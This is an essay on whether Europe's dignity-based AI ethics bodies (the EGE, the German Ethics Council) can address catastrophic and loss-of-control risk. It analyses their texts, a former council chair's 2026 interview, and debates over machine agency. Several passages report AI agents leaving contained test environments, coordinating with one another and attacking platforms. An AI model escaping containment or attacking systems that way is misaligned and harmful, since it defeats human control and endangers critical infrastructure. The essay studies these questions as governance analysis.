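# Whether European AI ethics based on human dignity can take in catastrophic risk

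## What are the two claims about European AI ethics and catastrophic risk?

European public bodies that give ethical advice on artificial intelligence base this advice on human dignity. Councils and expert groups in Brussels and Berlin ask how AI affects people's equal worth, their capacity to decide for themselves, and their fundamental rights. Since 2023, much of the public debate has been about a different worry, that very capable AI systems could bring disaster on a whole society or on humanity. It is an open question whether the European approach can address that worry. One claim is that it cannot, and that the councils have stayed out of a bitter quarrel among AI researchers only because their framework never included catastrophic risk. The opposing claim is that the councils can address it using their own ideas of responsibility and human control.

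### The bodies

An ethics body is a standing council or appointed expert group that advises a government, a parliament or the European Commission on ethics. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) grew out of a biotechnology panel that the Commission set up in 1991, and since 1997 its remit has covered every field of science and technology. *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156* (2021), which renewed the group's mandate, allows it up to 15 members, appointed by the Commission's president, and requires its advice to accord with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Members deliberate in confidence and in principle adopt their opinions by consensus. If they have to vote, a simple majority decides, and dissenting members may attach a minority opinion.

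Under its founding act, the German Ethics Council (2007) has 26 members from medicine, theology, philosophy, law and other disciplines. The Bundestag, the German parliament, proposes half of them and the government proposes the other half, and the Bundestag's president appoints them all. The act requires the council to represent a range of views. The council deliberates in public unless it chooses to meet in closed session, and members who disagree with an opinion may say so in the published text.

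The EU High-Level Expert Group on AI was a temporary body. In *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018), the Commission announced the group's 52 members, drawn from academia, business and civil society to advise on mid- and long-term challenges. The European Commission lists the group's two main products as the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, with seven requirements for AI systems, and a set of 33 policy and investment recommendations. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2020) reported that the group's mandate ended in July 2020 with a last paper on health care, manufacturing and the public sector.

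Technology assessment offices do related work, studying the consequences of technology, usually for a parliament. Ethics is only part of what they consider. EPTA, the European network of such offices, describes the work as an aid to the democratic control of innovation, on a model the US Congress pioneered in the 1970s. Some offices are parliamentary committees, some are units of a parliament's administration, and others are independent institutes. According to *Cross-European Technology Assessment*, the network's founders in 1990 included the German Bundestag's office (TAB), the European Parliament's office (STOA) and the Dutch Rathenau Institute.

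### Dignity, autonomy and fundamental rights

Human dignity means the equal worth of every person, which forbids treating anyone as a mere object. It comes first in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, where Article 1 reads: "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected." In the official explanations, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 1*, the drafters called dignity "the real basis of fundamental rights". They concluded that nobody may use a Charter right to harm another person's dignity, and that dignity must be respected even where the law restricts a right. The explanations do not have the force of law, but they are a recognised tool for interpreting the Charter, which has the same legal status as the EU treaties.

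Fundamental rights, such as the rights to life, privacy and equal treatment, are specific guarantees based on this worth. Article 1(1) of the German Basic Law declares dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. In Article 1(2), the German people "therefore" acknowledge inviolable human rights, which can be read to mean that people have rights because they have dignity.

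Both constitutional texts require the state to "respect" and "protect" dignity. Respecting dignity means that the state must not violate it, while protecting it means that the state must also act against dangers that others create. German lawyers call this second duty the *Schutzpflicht*, or duty to protect.

The link between autonomy and dignity comes from philosophy. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, distinguish the dignity that varies with rank, manners or merit from the intrinsic dignity of every human being. They trace intrinsic dignity to the Christian belief that God made humans in his image and to Kant, who held that persons have dignity because they can give moral rules to themselves. Autonomy is this capacity of persons to set their own norms and goals. European ethics bodies tend to reason in the other direction, from dignity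 to autonomy. They hold that because persons have dignity, others must leave them free to exercise this capacity, and that rights protect this freedom. They also deny that machines have the capacity.

The High-Level Expert Group started from this point, writing in its guidelines, as Wójcik quotes them, that "the human being enjoys a unique and inalienable moral status". *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) turns the idea into a scheme for engineers that derives the Charter's rights from dignity. It finds dignity at stake in discrimination, unjustified action, violations of privacy and changes in the job market. All of these happen to people now, under existing institutions, and lists like this one make the exclusion claim tempting.

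Rueda and colleagues doubt that the concept of dignity is very useful. Writers have invoked it to argue both for and against care robots for the elderly, and the word often stands in for something more concrete, such as non-discrimination or the avoidance of harm. Strictly, nobody can lose intrinsic dignity, so a critic who says that AI threatens it most likely means that someone is treating people as if they had none. Showing that dignity covers catastrophic risk therefore proves little, because such a flexible concept can be interpreted to cover almost any grave danger.

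### Catastrophic risk and the two camps

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity. Existential risk is catastrophic risk that threatens human survival or humanity's long-term future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces a one-sentence statement that hundreds of AI experts signed in 2023. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

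Such harm could come from someone using AI to design a biological weapon, or from a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. An ethics of persons clearly applies to the person who designs the weapon, but it is much less clear whether it applies to a system that nobody can stop.

Researchers who study the dangers of AI are often grouped by which dangers they prioritize. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls the difference mostly one of emphasis. The AI ethics camp works on present harms such as bias, deepfakes, loss of privacy and energy use. The AI safety camp works on what happens once AI can rival humanity for control. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places himself nearer to safety, sees competition for attention as the main conflict. He had expected the hostility to be mutual but found that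 calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. Two preliminary studies he reviews, both from 2023, suggest that attention to safety may not take anything away from ethics, though he considers neither conclusive.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, tried to measure the split. They gathered 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, mostly from laboratories and individual researchers, up to July 2025. They compared the vocabulary of the titles and abstracts, and one of them classified every paper by the risks and remedies it addressed. Words for catastrophic risk appeared almost only in the safety papers, and words for injustice and racial disparity almost only in the ethics papers. Ethics researchers often work with the people a system affects, but safety researchers hardly ever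 do. Both groups worry about opaque systems, irreproducible results and weak governance. The language of safety papers has also been moving towards that of ethics papers, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that AI writing tools may lately be making all papers sound alike.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also classify ways of handling the tension. People can attack the other side, refuse to engage with the disagreement, pursue separate agendas under one roof, or map the disagreement and work on shared problems, which is the approach they favour. They observe that refusal to engage is often presented as neutrality. If the exclusion claim is right, the calm of the European bodies looks more like this kind of refusal than like reconciliation. The survey cannot settle the matter. It leaves out legal, philosophical and governance work from other venues, so it would not have included a council's opinion,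 and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit that they assume a binary between ethics and safety for convenience.

Others reject the division into two camps. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) appeared after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and drew more than 30,000 signatures and a good deal of anger. It describes the stereotype of each camp and disputes it. It argues that the main real difference is how likely people think AI is to escape control. But people also disagree about many other questions, such as how soon AI could do most economically useful work and whether companies profit from talk of extinction, and plenty of them combine their answers in ways that fit neither stereotype. The objection seems right, and "camp" is best taken as a label for which harms someone puts first, rather than as the name of a party with members.

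The dispute extends beyond the English-speaking world to Europe, though Europe's ethics bodies may have stayed out of it. In *AI going rogue?* (2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who work in Fribourg and Karlsruhe and draw on technology assessment, review 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They find bold and often unsubstantiated claims, and they argue that such speculation is bad for the regulation of actual AI harms. They also note that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning before the European Parliament in September 2023.

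### The two claims as arguments

Both claims are reconstructions. Each has authors who hold part of it, but the nearest published positions stop short of the full argument. The exclusion claim can be put like this:

1. European ethics bodies derive their advice on AI from dignity, autonomy and fundamental rights.
2. These concepts pick out wrongs that people or institutions do to persons, such as discriminating against them or deciding their cases by an opaque procedure.
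3. A catastrophe through loss of control does not have that form. Nobody need have intended it, and the bodies deny that a machine can be the one who acts.
4. Catastrophic risk therefore stays out of their advice.
5. The camps quarrel over how to rank present harms against catastrophic risk, and a body that considers only present harms has nothing to rank.
6. The absence of the risk therefore explains why these bodies have not split into camps.

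Dorothea Winter, an ethicist at the Humanist University Berlin, comes close to this in practice. She spoke at a Commission seminar on 8 June 2026, according to Humanists International's *Humanists warn EU of AI monopolies, urge public ownership and human control* (2026). In *Quo vadis, AI?*, Winter (2026) starts from the EU's founding values, the first of which is dignity, and dismisses talk of "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better versions of itself, as a distraction from pressing questions about specific systems. She gives a reason for leaving the risk out, but no theory of why ethics bodies lack camps. Neither do Bareis and colleagues, since they take a side in the quarrel.

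The claim has two parts that need separate evidence. The first is that the risk is absent from what the bodies wrote, which can be checked by reading their documents. The second is that this absence explains the lack of conflict among their members, but there are other possible explanations. The EGE seeks consensus behind closed doors, so its members could disagree sharply without outsiders noticing. The High-Level Expert Group finished its work almost three years before the open letter of 2023. The German Ethics Council is a better test because its members may publish dissent. The drafting of the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines is the best test because some members raised the risk and others resisted.

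The integration claim can be put as follows:

1. States must protect dignity and fundamental rights as well as respect them.
2. A catastrophe would destroy lives, and with them every right that the victims had, or it would leave the survivors unable to govern themselves.
3. Ethics bodies demand that humans answer for what AI systems do and keep control of them. Loss of control is the extreme case of what this demand rules out.
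4. The duties reach beyond people now alive. In the preamble to its Charter the European Union ties the enjoyment of rights to duties towards the human community and future generations.
5. The concepts can therefore take in catastrophic risk without a new moral foundation.

The closest published argument is *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It treats the right to life as the core right from which the others follow and concludes that states must assess the threat from AI and take steps against it. This supports the premises about protection and about lives. But the argument concerns states' duties under international human rights law, and it does not settle whether the councils' ideas of responsibility and human control extend that far.

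### Three levels of inclusion

An argument for one claim may not address the other. The councils' principles could apply to extinction even if no council mentions it, so deriving a duty to prevent extinction from human dignity does not show that any council noticed that duty. Separating three levels at which a text can include a risk helps distinguish the claims.

For example, a town below an old dam might have a building code based on the principle that every home must be safe for the people in it. The code *names* the risk of a dam failure if it mentions the dam, even if only to call the danger remote. The principle *covers* the risk whether or not anyone thought of it, because a flooded home is not safe. The risk *changes the recommendations* if the code has a rule that it would not have without the dam, such as a ban on building in the path of the flood. A ban on basement bedrooms because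 of damp does not count, even if it saves lives when the dam breaks.

A text can cover a risk in its principles but not in its recommendations, as Winter's statement does. She mentions self-improving AI, a common element of loss-of-control scenarios, but dismisses it. Yet she also insists that someone must be answerable for every consequential decision an AI system helps to make, and a system beyond anyone's control would be one of the worst possible breaches of that principle. She recommends a right to human review of automated decisions, a say for workers over AI in the workplace, and a public trust to govern computing infrastructure and training data. She could have made all these recommendations even if nobody had ever worried about an AI catastrophe.

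## What do Europe's dignity-based texts on AI say about catastrophe?

The EGE wrote a general text on AI in 2018, and the German Ethics Council wrote one in 2023. Neither made catastrophe its subject, though both came close. Where each turned to something else tells us more than the absence of the word "catastrophe".

### The European Group on Ethics in 2018

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) adopted its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* on 9 March 2018. The statement describes what the technology can do, sets out the moral questions it raises and proposes nine principles drawn from the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The group meant the principles as a first step towards international standards and legislation.

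These texts already describe most parts of a loss-of-control scenario. Google Brain, then an AI research team at Google, "develops AI that allegedly builds AI better and faster than humans can". Machines carry out more and more tasks without human control. Many operate unsupervised in the world and may do things that neither their designers nor their owners foresaw. Countries and large companies are investing enormous sums, and superpowers want to lead the research. Someone from the AI safety camp would combine these observations into a single worry, that rivals in a hurry will build systems that design their own successors in ways nobody can understand.

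The EGE mentions Google Brain's work on AI that builds AI in a paragraph about opacity, next to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess to world-champion level in four hours. The members complain that people can no longer scrutinise such systems, because nobody can establish how a system reached its result and the data it learned from may no longer be available. They conclude that old biases and errors become fixed in the system. They do not ask where AI that builds AI could lead, perhaps because they seem to have doubted Google's claim, which they qualified with "allegedly".

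The EGE's members also knew of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, some of which deal with catastrophic and existential risk and with AI that improves itself. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, had launched them. The EGE calls the principles one of the leading initiatives for the responsible development of AI. It notes that most of the signatories are scientists, AI researchers and people from industry, but it does not discuss the content of the principles. A page later, it warns against letting certain regions, disciplines, demographics or industry actors dominate the debate. It does not say whether this warning refers to Asilomar. If it does, the reservation is about who wrote the principles and does not show what the members thought of the danger.

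The EGE's members did want a wider debate. They object to the trolley problem because it invites people to calculate lives lost against lives saved. In the driverless version of this thought experiment, a car must choose whom to hit. The members would rather ask which design decisions led to the predicament. That would be a good question about loss of control too, since once nobody can stop a system, only the earlier decisions are left to criticise. The EGE asks it about cars, then moves on to weapons, trading software and assistants such as Siri and Alexa.

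One of the EGE's questions concerns harm to a whole society. The members ask how to prevent attacks on democratic systems, and the scoring of citizens, from becoming a basis for dominance by those with access to the technology. Such dominance would count as a catastrophe on a broad definition, but the question is about what powerful people might do with AI, and those people can be named, resisted and held responsible. The members raise no comparable question about a system that escapes everyone's control.

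### Nine principles and the traces of a larger danger

The nine principles are human dignity; autonomy; responsibility; justice, equity and solidarity; democracy; the rule of law and accountability; security and safety; data protection and privacy; and sustainability. Under dignity, the EGE asks for limits on classifying people by algorithm, especially without their knowledge, and on letting people believe a machine is human. Under justice, it wants developers to find and neutralise discriminatory biases in their data. Under privacy, it raises the possibility of a new right to meaningful human contact. All of these concerns involve a person or institution wronging somebody, as the exclusion claim predicts.

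Four of the principles have a wider reach, including autonomy, responsibility and security. Autonomy requires systems to be transparent and predictable, because users could not otherwise intervene in or terminate them when they thought it morally necessary. Responsibility includes a precautionary approach, and AI should pose no "unacceptable risks of harm to human beings". Security requires strict tests before release, covering the safety of users and surroundings, reliability (including resistance to hacking) and people's emotional safety when dealing with machines. The members also want special attention paid to the potential weaponisation of AI in cybersecurity, finance, infrastructure and armed conflict.

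Of the EGE's principles, sustainability covers catastrophic risk most fully. It requires AI to accord with the human responsibility to ensure "the basic preconditions for life on our planet", the continued prospering of humankind and a good environment for future generations. An AI system that ended humanity would plainly violate this principle. Reaching that conclusion doesn't require stretching the concept of dignity, so the complaint by Rueda and colleagues about dignity's flexibility has little force here.

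But the members seem to have been thinking of ecological damage. In their next sentence they say that strategies to keep future technologies from harming human life and nature should rest on policies that put environmental protection and sustainability first. Such policies make sense for a technology that uses up energy and raw materials. The principle is broad enough to also cover a system that people cannot switch off, but these policies would be an odd way to prepare for one.

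The test from the dam example, whether a rule would exist without the danger, gives a mixed result for the recommendations. If nobody on the EGE had ever heard of an AI catastrophe, the members would still want tests before release, which they justify by the right to bodily and mental integrity, and precaution, which they justify by the potential for misuse. They would still want users to be able to terminate a system, because they think users should remain free to decide what to delegate. They would also still ask the European Commission to launch a process that leads to an international ethical and legal framework and to find out whether existing law is adequate.

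This recommendation arguably reflects some concern about weaponisation, the deliberate use of AI to cause large-scale harm. The EGE explicitly mentions infrastructure, and an attacker who used AI to bring down a country's power grid could harm a whole society. But the recommendation asks only for "special attention", which sets no limit on what anyone may build and assigns no task to any authority. Nothing in it reflects concern about loss of control.

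The EGE also makes a broader appeal that is closer to the concerns of the safety camp. It calls for systematic research into the ethics, law and governance of systems that can act on the world without their users' direct control, and describes this as a matter of great urgency. It also complains that current discussions sometimes lack an overview of the technologies likely to arrive within a decade. That decade ends in 2028, and reports of AI agents leaving their test environments appeared well before then. The EGE was right that foresight was lacking, but it offered no scenarios of its own.

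The EGE came close to the subject of catastrophe several times without addressing it, but this does not amount to a decision to exclude the risk. It did not argue that catastrophe is too improbable to consider, or that it distracts from real problems, as Winter did eight years later. This supports the exclusion claim's premise that the risk stayed out of the advice, but not the stronger idea that the framework had no place for it, because the risk would fit under the sustainability principle.

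### The German Ethics Council in 2023

In October 2020 the president of the Bundestag asked the German council for a multidisciplinary treatise on the ethics of relations between humans and machines. The council held a public hearing with computer scientists in February 2021 and published its opinion on 20 March 2023, days before the open letter that called for a pause in AI training. The request and the plan of the work therefore predate the public dispute over extinction from AI.

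In its summary, the German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023) examines what happens when people hand over to machines tasks that only humans used to do. The Council considers AI good to the extent that it expands human authorship, the capacity to be the originator of one's own actions and life, and bad to the extent that it diminishes that capacity.

The council applies the measure to four fields, chosen because AI had already changed them broadly or might soon do so. In medicine, AI may improve diagnosis and tailor treatment. In schools, it may help teach knowledge and skills. In public communication, online platforms' algorithms influence which information people see. In public administration, software helps officials assess or monitor people in welfare and policing. Each field centres on a recognisable person, such as a patient or a pupil, whose scope for action AI may widen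 or narrow.

The council then moves from the four fields to ten overarching themes, with general recommendations for each. It chose themes that are relevant in all four fields, such as bias, which occurs in both hospitals and welfare offices. This method excludes any danger that appears in none of the four fields, however grave, so the council could leave catastrophe off its list without taking a view on how likely it is.

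The page counts in the full German text of the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Mensch und Maschine* (2023) fit this account. Public communication takes up nearly 50 pages and medicine nearly 30. No chapter or section has superintelligence, catastrophe or loss of control as its heading. But two of the ten themes, at about three pages each, concern dangers that could grow far beyond a single patient or pupil.

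The first of these is theme seven, on critical infrastructure, dependence and resilience. Societies rely on a small number of systems, such as power and water, and a failure there harms everyone at once. If AI becomes part of these systems, dependence on it itself becomes a danger, whether a failure comes from an attack, a fault or AI behaving in a way nobody intended. A rule that made infrastructure more resilient could help in all three cases.

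Theme eight combines path dependence, secondary use and the danger of misuse. Path dependence means that early choices make later alternatives expensive or impossible, as when an authority builds all its records around one supplier's software and can no longer switch. Secondary use means using data or technology for a new purpose. Both ideas bear on catastrophic risk, because people who worry about AI catastrophes worry most about irreversible mistakes, and a tool for finding medicines could also help someone design poisons.

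The German council's philosophy and recommendations both contain concepts that could cover catastrophic risk, but this does not show that the risk shaped the recommendations. In its press release, the Deutscher Ethikrat (2023) lists avoiding dependence and misuse alongside avoiding bias and an unwanted loss of human skills. These are ordinary reasons for caution about any powerful technology, and they are enough to explain why the themes appear. The council could have written about infrastructure in much the same way without having heard of the extinction debate, since power cuts and computer viruses are reason enough for concern.

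The German Ethics Council's discussion of strong AI would have been the natural place to bring up machines more capable than humans. The council recalls that computer ethicists came to doubt whether the general or strong AI that some researchers promised "could – or should – ever become reality". "Should" raises the question of whether anyone ought to build it. But the council reports this doubt as part of the history of AI, and takes up a different question when it sets out its own terms.

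The council distinguishes three kinds of AI. Narrow AI simulates a human capacity in one domain. Broad AI does so across several domains, which the council regards as a difference of degree. Strong AI goes beyond even a perfect simulation of human thought and has mental states, insight and emotions. By these definitions, a system could outperform people at every intellectual task and still count as broad AI. People concerned with AI safety fear such a system, because a machine can be hard to stop without having emotions. The council's distinction between strong AI and the rest depends on whether a system has a mind, so it can't be used to pick out the most dangerous machines.

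The council does describe a slower loss of control. Armin Grunwald, a council member who heads a technology assessment institute in Karlsruhe, explained the concern in Euro Security's *We insist that people continue to have the last word*. People tend to trust an automated system's output more than human judgement, which is known as automation bias. An official may keep the formal right to overrule the software but hardly ever use it. Grunwald feared that this could lead to a "creeping loss of human autonomy and freedom".

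If the same thing happened in every office and hospital, a society could lose much of its power to govern itself without any machine having rebelled. This case is a problem for the exclusion claim, which holds that dignity-based ethics covers only wrongs with a culprit, because nobody in Grunwald's account does anything very wrong. Yet his scenario is not a full loss of control, since the official could still correct the machine but does not. The remedy is to restore the habit of judging for oneself, which depends on the machine accepting correction.

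The council does not avoid catastrophe on principle, since in 2014 it dealt with the catastrophic misuse of biological research. Its opinion on AI is best read as covering catastrophic risk without making it the main subject. Losing the ability to direct AI systems would be an extreme reduction of human authorship, and the opinion's themes of infrastructure and misuse point to some of the ways large harm could occur. But its recommendations grew out of the four everyday fields.

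### The German council in 2026

The German council has since returned to AI in advice on social media. In October 2025 Julia Klöckner, the president of the Bundestag, asked it about a minimum age for using social media. The council answered on 11 June 2026 with 13 recommendations, announced in the German Ethics Council's *No blanket social media ban for children and teenagers* (2026), and rejected new statutory age limits. According to its newsletter, the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Infobrief* (2026), it wants a general ban on features that encourage excessive use, more attention to the risks that generative AI poses to children, and better protection for children and the democratic process from manipulation. None of the 13 recommendations covers catastrophic risk, which advice about children's use of the internet need not address.

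The council was also working that year on long-term care and on neurotechnology (devices that read or influence brain activity), with an opinion on neurotechnology due in 2027. Its next publication, on 2 December, was about care and came months after the first reports of AI agents attacking online platforms. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Deutscher Ethikrat* (2026), it runs to more than 100 pages, makes 31 recommendations and starts from the premise that a humane society must guarantee all its members access to care worthy of human beings. Because an opinion takes many months to prepare, a council of this kind can respond only slowly to a field that changes within weeks, and it would be unfair to read the choice of subject as a reaction to the summer's events.

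This suggests a procedural explanation for some of the silence on catastrophe. Parliament set the question for both the 2023 opinion and the 2026 advice on children, and it did not ask about catastrophe in either case. No members of Austria's bioethics commission attended the meeting of German-speaking ethics councils in Berlin in May 2026, because the appointment of new members had been pending for more than a year. The commission's silence while it had no members is not evidence about whether dignity-based ethics can take in catastrophic risk.

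A talk at the same meeting suggests what these councils do find alarming. Ralf Jox, a medical ethicist on the Swiss national commission, spoke about neurotechnology that can decode a person's inner monologue. He called mental privacy a safeguard for the foundations of human dignity. He warned that such neurotechnology could eventually turn people from individual subjects into entities that others steer digitally, with fundamentally illiberal consequences.

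This is speculation about the distant effects of a technology on humanity, and the Deutscher Ethikrat reports it without embarrassment, so a reluctance to speculate can hardly explain why AI catastrophe is off the agenda. In this scenario, unlike in loss of control, somebody reads the mind and somebody does the steering, which makes it a textbook case of treating a person as an object. One speaker at one meeting cannot prove a general pattern, but we would expect this contrast if the exclusion claim were true, and it is better evidence for that claim than the mere absence of the word "extinction".

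The council also considers dangers to whole societies, not only to identifiable people. Its annual conference, in Weimar on 17 June 2026, was about how to protect democracy. The council's chair, Helmut Frister, said the aim was to analyse threatening developments and counter them where possible.

### A former chair takes up the risk

The clearest statement on catastrophic risk from anyone connected with these bodies came from Alena Buyx, a former chair of the German Ethics Council, speaking as an individual. In a September 2026 interview with the Funke newspapers, she said that researchers had been warning of uncontrollable AI risks for many years and that the warnings were not hysterical. She also said she took it very seriously that even the developers were warning of the gravest harm. The news agency dts summarised the interview in *Buyx warnt vor unkontrollierbaren KI-Risiken* (2026),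 "Buyx warns of uncontrollable AI risks".

Buyx was especially concerned about reports of AI agents that had left the secure environments meant to contain them, coordinated with one another and attacked platforms. She said that such attacks could in future affect hospitals, energy suppliers or waterworks, and that nobody should dismiss this as an abstract scenario. These institutions would presumably fall under critical infrastructure, the council's seventh theme of 2023. Her concern adds a new kind of threat to that theme, in which the AI systems themselves escape human control.

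She then concluded that companies must get their systems, and the risks that come with them, reliably under control before the race continues. They must also disclose what they are developing, and the state needs effective means of regulating it. Anybody who distrusts large technology companies might demand disclosure, but someone worried only about bias or privacy would have little reason to demand that control come before further competition. That demand would also affect the pace of development itself, so by the test of the dam, the risk has changed the recommendation.

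Buyx was speaking for herself, and the agency's summary does not report that she appealed to human dignity. She appealed to control and responsibility, both central terms in the 2018 and 2023 texts, and doubted that the companies could live up to their responsibility unaided. Her interview is therefore good evidence that someone who has led an ethics council can use its vocabulary to demand action against catastrophic risk, but it does not indicate whether a council of 26 people would agree to do so.

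She was not alone in Germany. Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz* reports that more than 150 German professors had signed an appeal for red lines and binding safety standards, organised by the citizens' initiative PauseAI for the 2026 AI summit. The article also mentions that Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, to protecting human beings in the age of AI. By 2026, the German council could draw on both this public debate and its former chair's example if it wanted to return to the subject.

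These two bodies do not represent all of Europe. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, France's digital ethics committee and the parliamentary technology assessment offices worked under their own mandates, and the EGE's omissions do not show what these others left out. Whether we should fear AI was under discussion in Brussels in 2018, the year of the EGE's statement. The European Parliament's technology assessment office, STOA, published a collection on the question that year, including a proposal for an AI charter by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger.

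| Text | Date | Does it name the risk? | Do its principles cover it? | Does the risk change its recommendations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGE, statement on AI | March 2018 | Domination by people, as a question; loss of control and extinction, no | Yes, most clearly through sustainability | Faintly for weaponisation; not for loss of control |
| German Ethics Council, opinion on AI | March 2023 | No chapter or overarching theme on it | Yes, through human authorship | Probably not; infrastructure and misuse have everyday grounds |
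| German Ethics Council, advice on children online | June 2026 | Not in the 13 recommendations | Outside its subject | No |
| Buyx, personal statement | September 2026 | Yes | Yes, through responsibility and control | Yes, control before further competition |

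## Does denying that machines can act rule out loss of control?

The German Ethics Council's 2023 opinion has little on catastrophe, partly because the council chose to focus on four everyday fields. The council also holds that machines cannot act, which could serve as a philosophical reason for the omission. Escaping, resisting and seizing power all sound like actions, so if machines cannot act, perhaps none could ever escape human control. An ethics body could then justify ignoring loss of control.

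The council does not draw this conclusion, but the exclusion claim depends on it, at least in its strong form, which holds that catastrophic risk is foreign to the concepts of dignity-based ethics.

### The council's argument

In its summary, the German Ethics Council spreads the reasoning over paragraphs 35 to 43. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. An activity is an action, in the strict sense, only if it is purposive, intentional and controlled.
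2. Machines have no intentions of their own.
3. Machines therefore do not act in the strict sense, even when they carry out complex operations that change the world.
4. Only a being that can act in this sense can bear moral responsibility.
5. Machines therefore bear no responsibility, and it stays with the people behind them.

An action in the strict sense has a person as its author, which excludes much of what people do, such as sneezing or tripping over a kerb. Authorship makes autonomy possible, because only the originator of an action can guide it by their own maxim. The denial that machines act is therefore close to the centre of the council's ethics.

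The argument that machines cannot act rests mainly on the premise that they have no intentions. In paragraph 35 the Deutscher Ethikrat only assumes this, beginning the German sentence with "Unterstellt man" ("if one assumes"), but two paragraphs later it asserts the premise outright. It then calls it "sensible" to reserve the word "action" for humans, which is partly advice about how to talk. Its reasons are that a looser use would make the idea of an actor too broad, and that some machines now imitate people so well that their output seems intentional.

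The council supports the premise in paragraphs 50 to 56, where it criticises functionalism. Functionalists hold that a mental state is fully described by what it does, so a computer could have the same state as a brain if it did the same job. The council objects that sensations have a felt quality that outward behaviour does not reveal. It adds that human reason is embodied, in that people learn to think by living in a body among other people. It doubts that even a complex machine could ever take part in such a practice.

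The statements of the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) vary in how firmly they deny that machines can act. At the press conference on the opinion (*Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*), Buyx (2023) asked whether there could be a strong, independent machine intelligence equal to the human kind, and whether future machines could act intentionally in the full sense. Her short answer to both was "no". But the members had not agreed on anything so definite, and in a footnote to the full opinion the council records a dispute over whether machines lack genuine understanding in principle or only now and in the foreseeable future. The council has translated only the summary into English, so readers without German will miss the disagreement.

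### Julian Nida-Rümelin's digital humanism

Buyx left the longer answer to Julian Nida-Rümelin, a philosopher who was then one of the council's deputy chairs. He told the press that the council opposed both the idea that a human being is a highly developed machine and the habit of describing AI as if it were human. Both objections belong to a programme he calls digital humanism, which he and a co-author set out before the council began its work. In *Digital Humanism*, a translation of their 2018 German book, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022) defend human reason and authorship against what they see as a mistaken picture of AI, and they describe strong AI as "a form of anti-humanism".

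In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin uses "strong AI" to name a thesis rather than a kind of machine. The thesis is that there is no categorical difference between what computers do and human thought. He rejects it, and he also rejects "weak AI", the view that computers could in principle simulate all human thinking and deciding.

He relies on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room to argue against strong AI. In this thought experiment, someone who reads no Chinese sits in a locked room with a set of rules in English. Sheets of Chinese characters come in, and the person uses the rules to match their shapes and hand other characters out. A Chinese speaker outside concludes that somebody in the room is fluent, but the person inside understands nothing. The argument is that computers likewise process symbols without understanding them. Searle later claimed that a computer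 does not even process symbols, because it physically contains only electrical states that people interpret as symbols and rules.

Nida-Rümelin adds that behaviour does not always match mental states in humans either. A patient at the dentist may be in pain while holding perfectly still. So it is a mistake to equate a mental state with the behaviour that usually goes with it, whether in patients or in chatbots.

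This position still has defenders, even as the systems have improved. In an interview that returned to Searle's objection (Perperidis and Floridi, 2025), the philosopher of information Luciano Floridi agreed that creating and processing meaning is distinctively human. Even if he, Searle and Nida-Rümelin are all correct, the Chinese room still gives good answers. If the people outside acted on those answers, by moving money or opening a valve, the consequences would be the same as if a fluent speaker had written them.

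The council concludes from the story that the people who know Chinese are the ones who wrote the rules. That is true of a rulebook, but it applies less well to machine learning, where no one writes the rules that the finished system follows. The council itself notes that even experts who can read all of an algorithm's code generally can't fully understand the strategies it arrives at in training. So if the room ran on machine learning, there may be nobody outside who understands the rules, as well as nobody inside who understands the answers, which is worse for control than the situation Searle described.

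Nida-Rümelin's case against weak AI looks more relevant because it concerns what machines can do. He appeals to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with mechanically checkable axioms, if it is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. Nida-Rümelin takes this to suggest that human insight goes beyond anything a machine could do. The usual reply is that we can see that such a statement is true only if we know the system is consistent, and nobody has shown that we could know this about a system complicated enough to describe our own minds.

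He also claims that algorithms cannot handle even proofs in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". This is too strong. A program that searches long enough will find a proof of any valid formula, although no program can tell in every case that a formula has no proof.

His remaining argument is that if people were as predictable as a deterministic machine, one could in principle work out all future knowledge in advance, and nothing would be a genuine innovation. He finds it more plausible that weak AI is false. Even if he is right about this and about Gödel, it follows only that some part of human thought lies beyond computers. But to get out of hand, a system only has to be better than the people in charge of it at whatever they rely on to stop it.

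### From having no mind to posing no danger

The council's conclusion rules out loss of control only if a machine would need intentions to escape human control. The council does not assert this in its summary, and several passages there count against it.

The clearest passage is paragraph 62. In the English version, the Deutscher Ethikrat grants that "using AI systems" can have morally problematic consequences, which implies a human user. In the German version, the council writes more directly that AI systems can cause morally problematic results ("durch KI-Systeme verursacht"), even though responsibility remains with people. On this account, a machine can cause harm without being capable of responsibility for it. In its press release, the Deutscher Ethikrat (2023) also demanded that AI should not impair people's options for control, a demand that would be pointless if a thing without intentions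 could never impair them.

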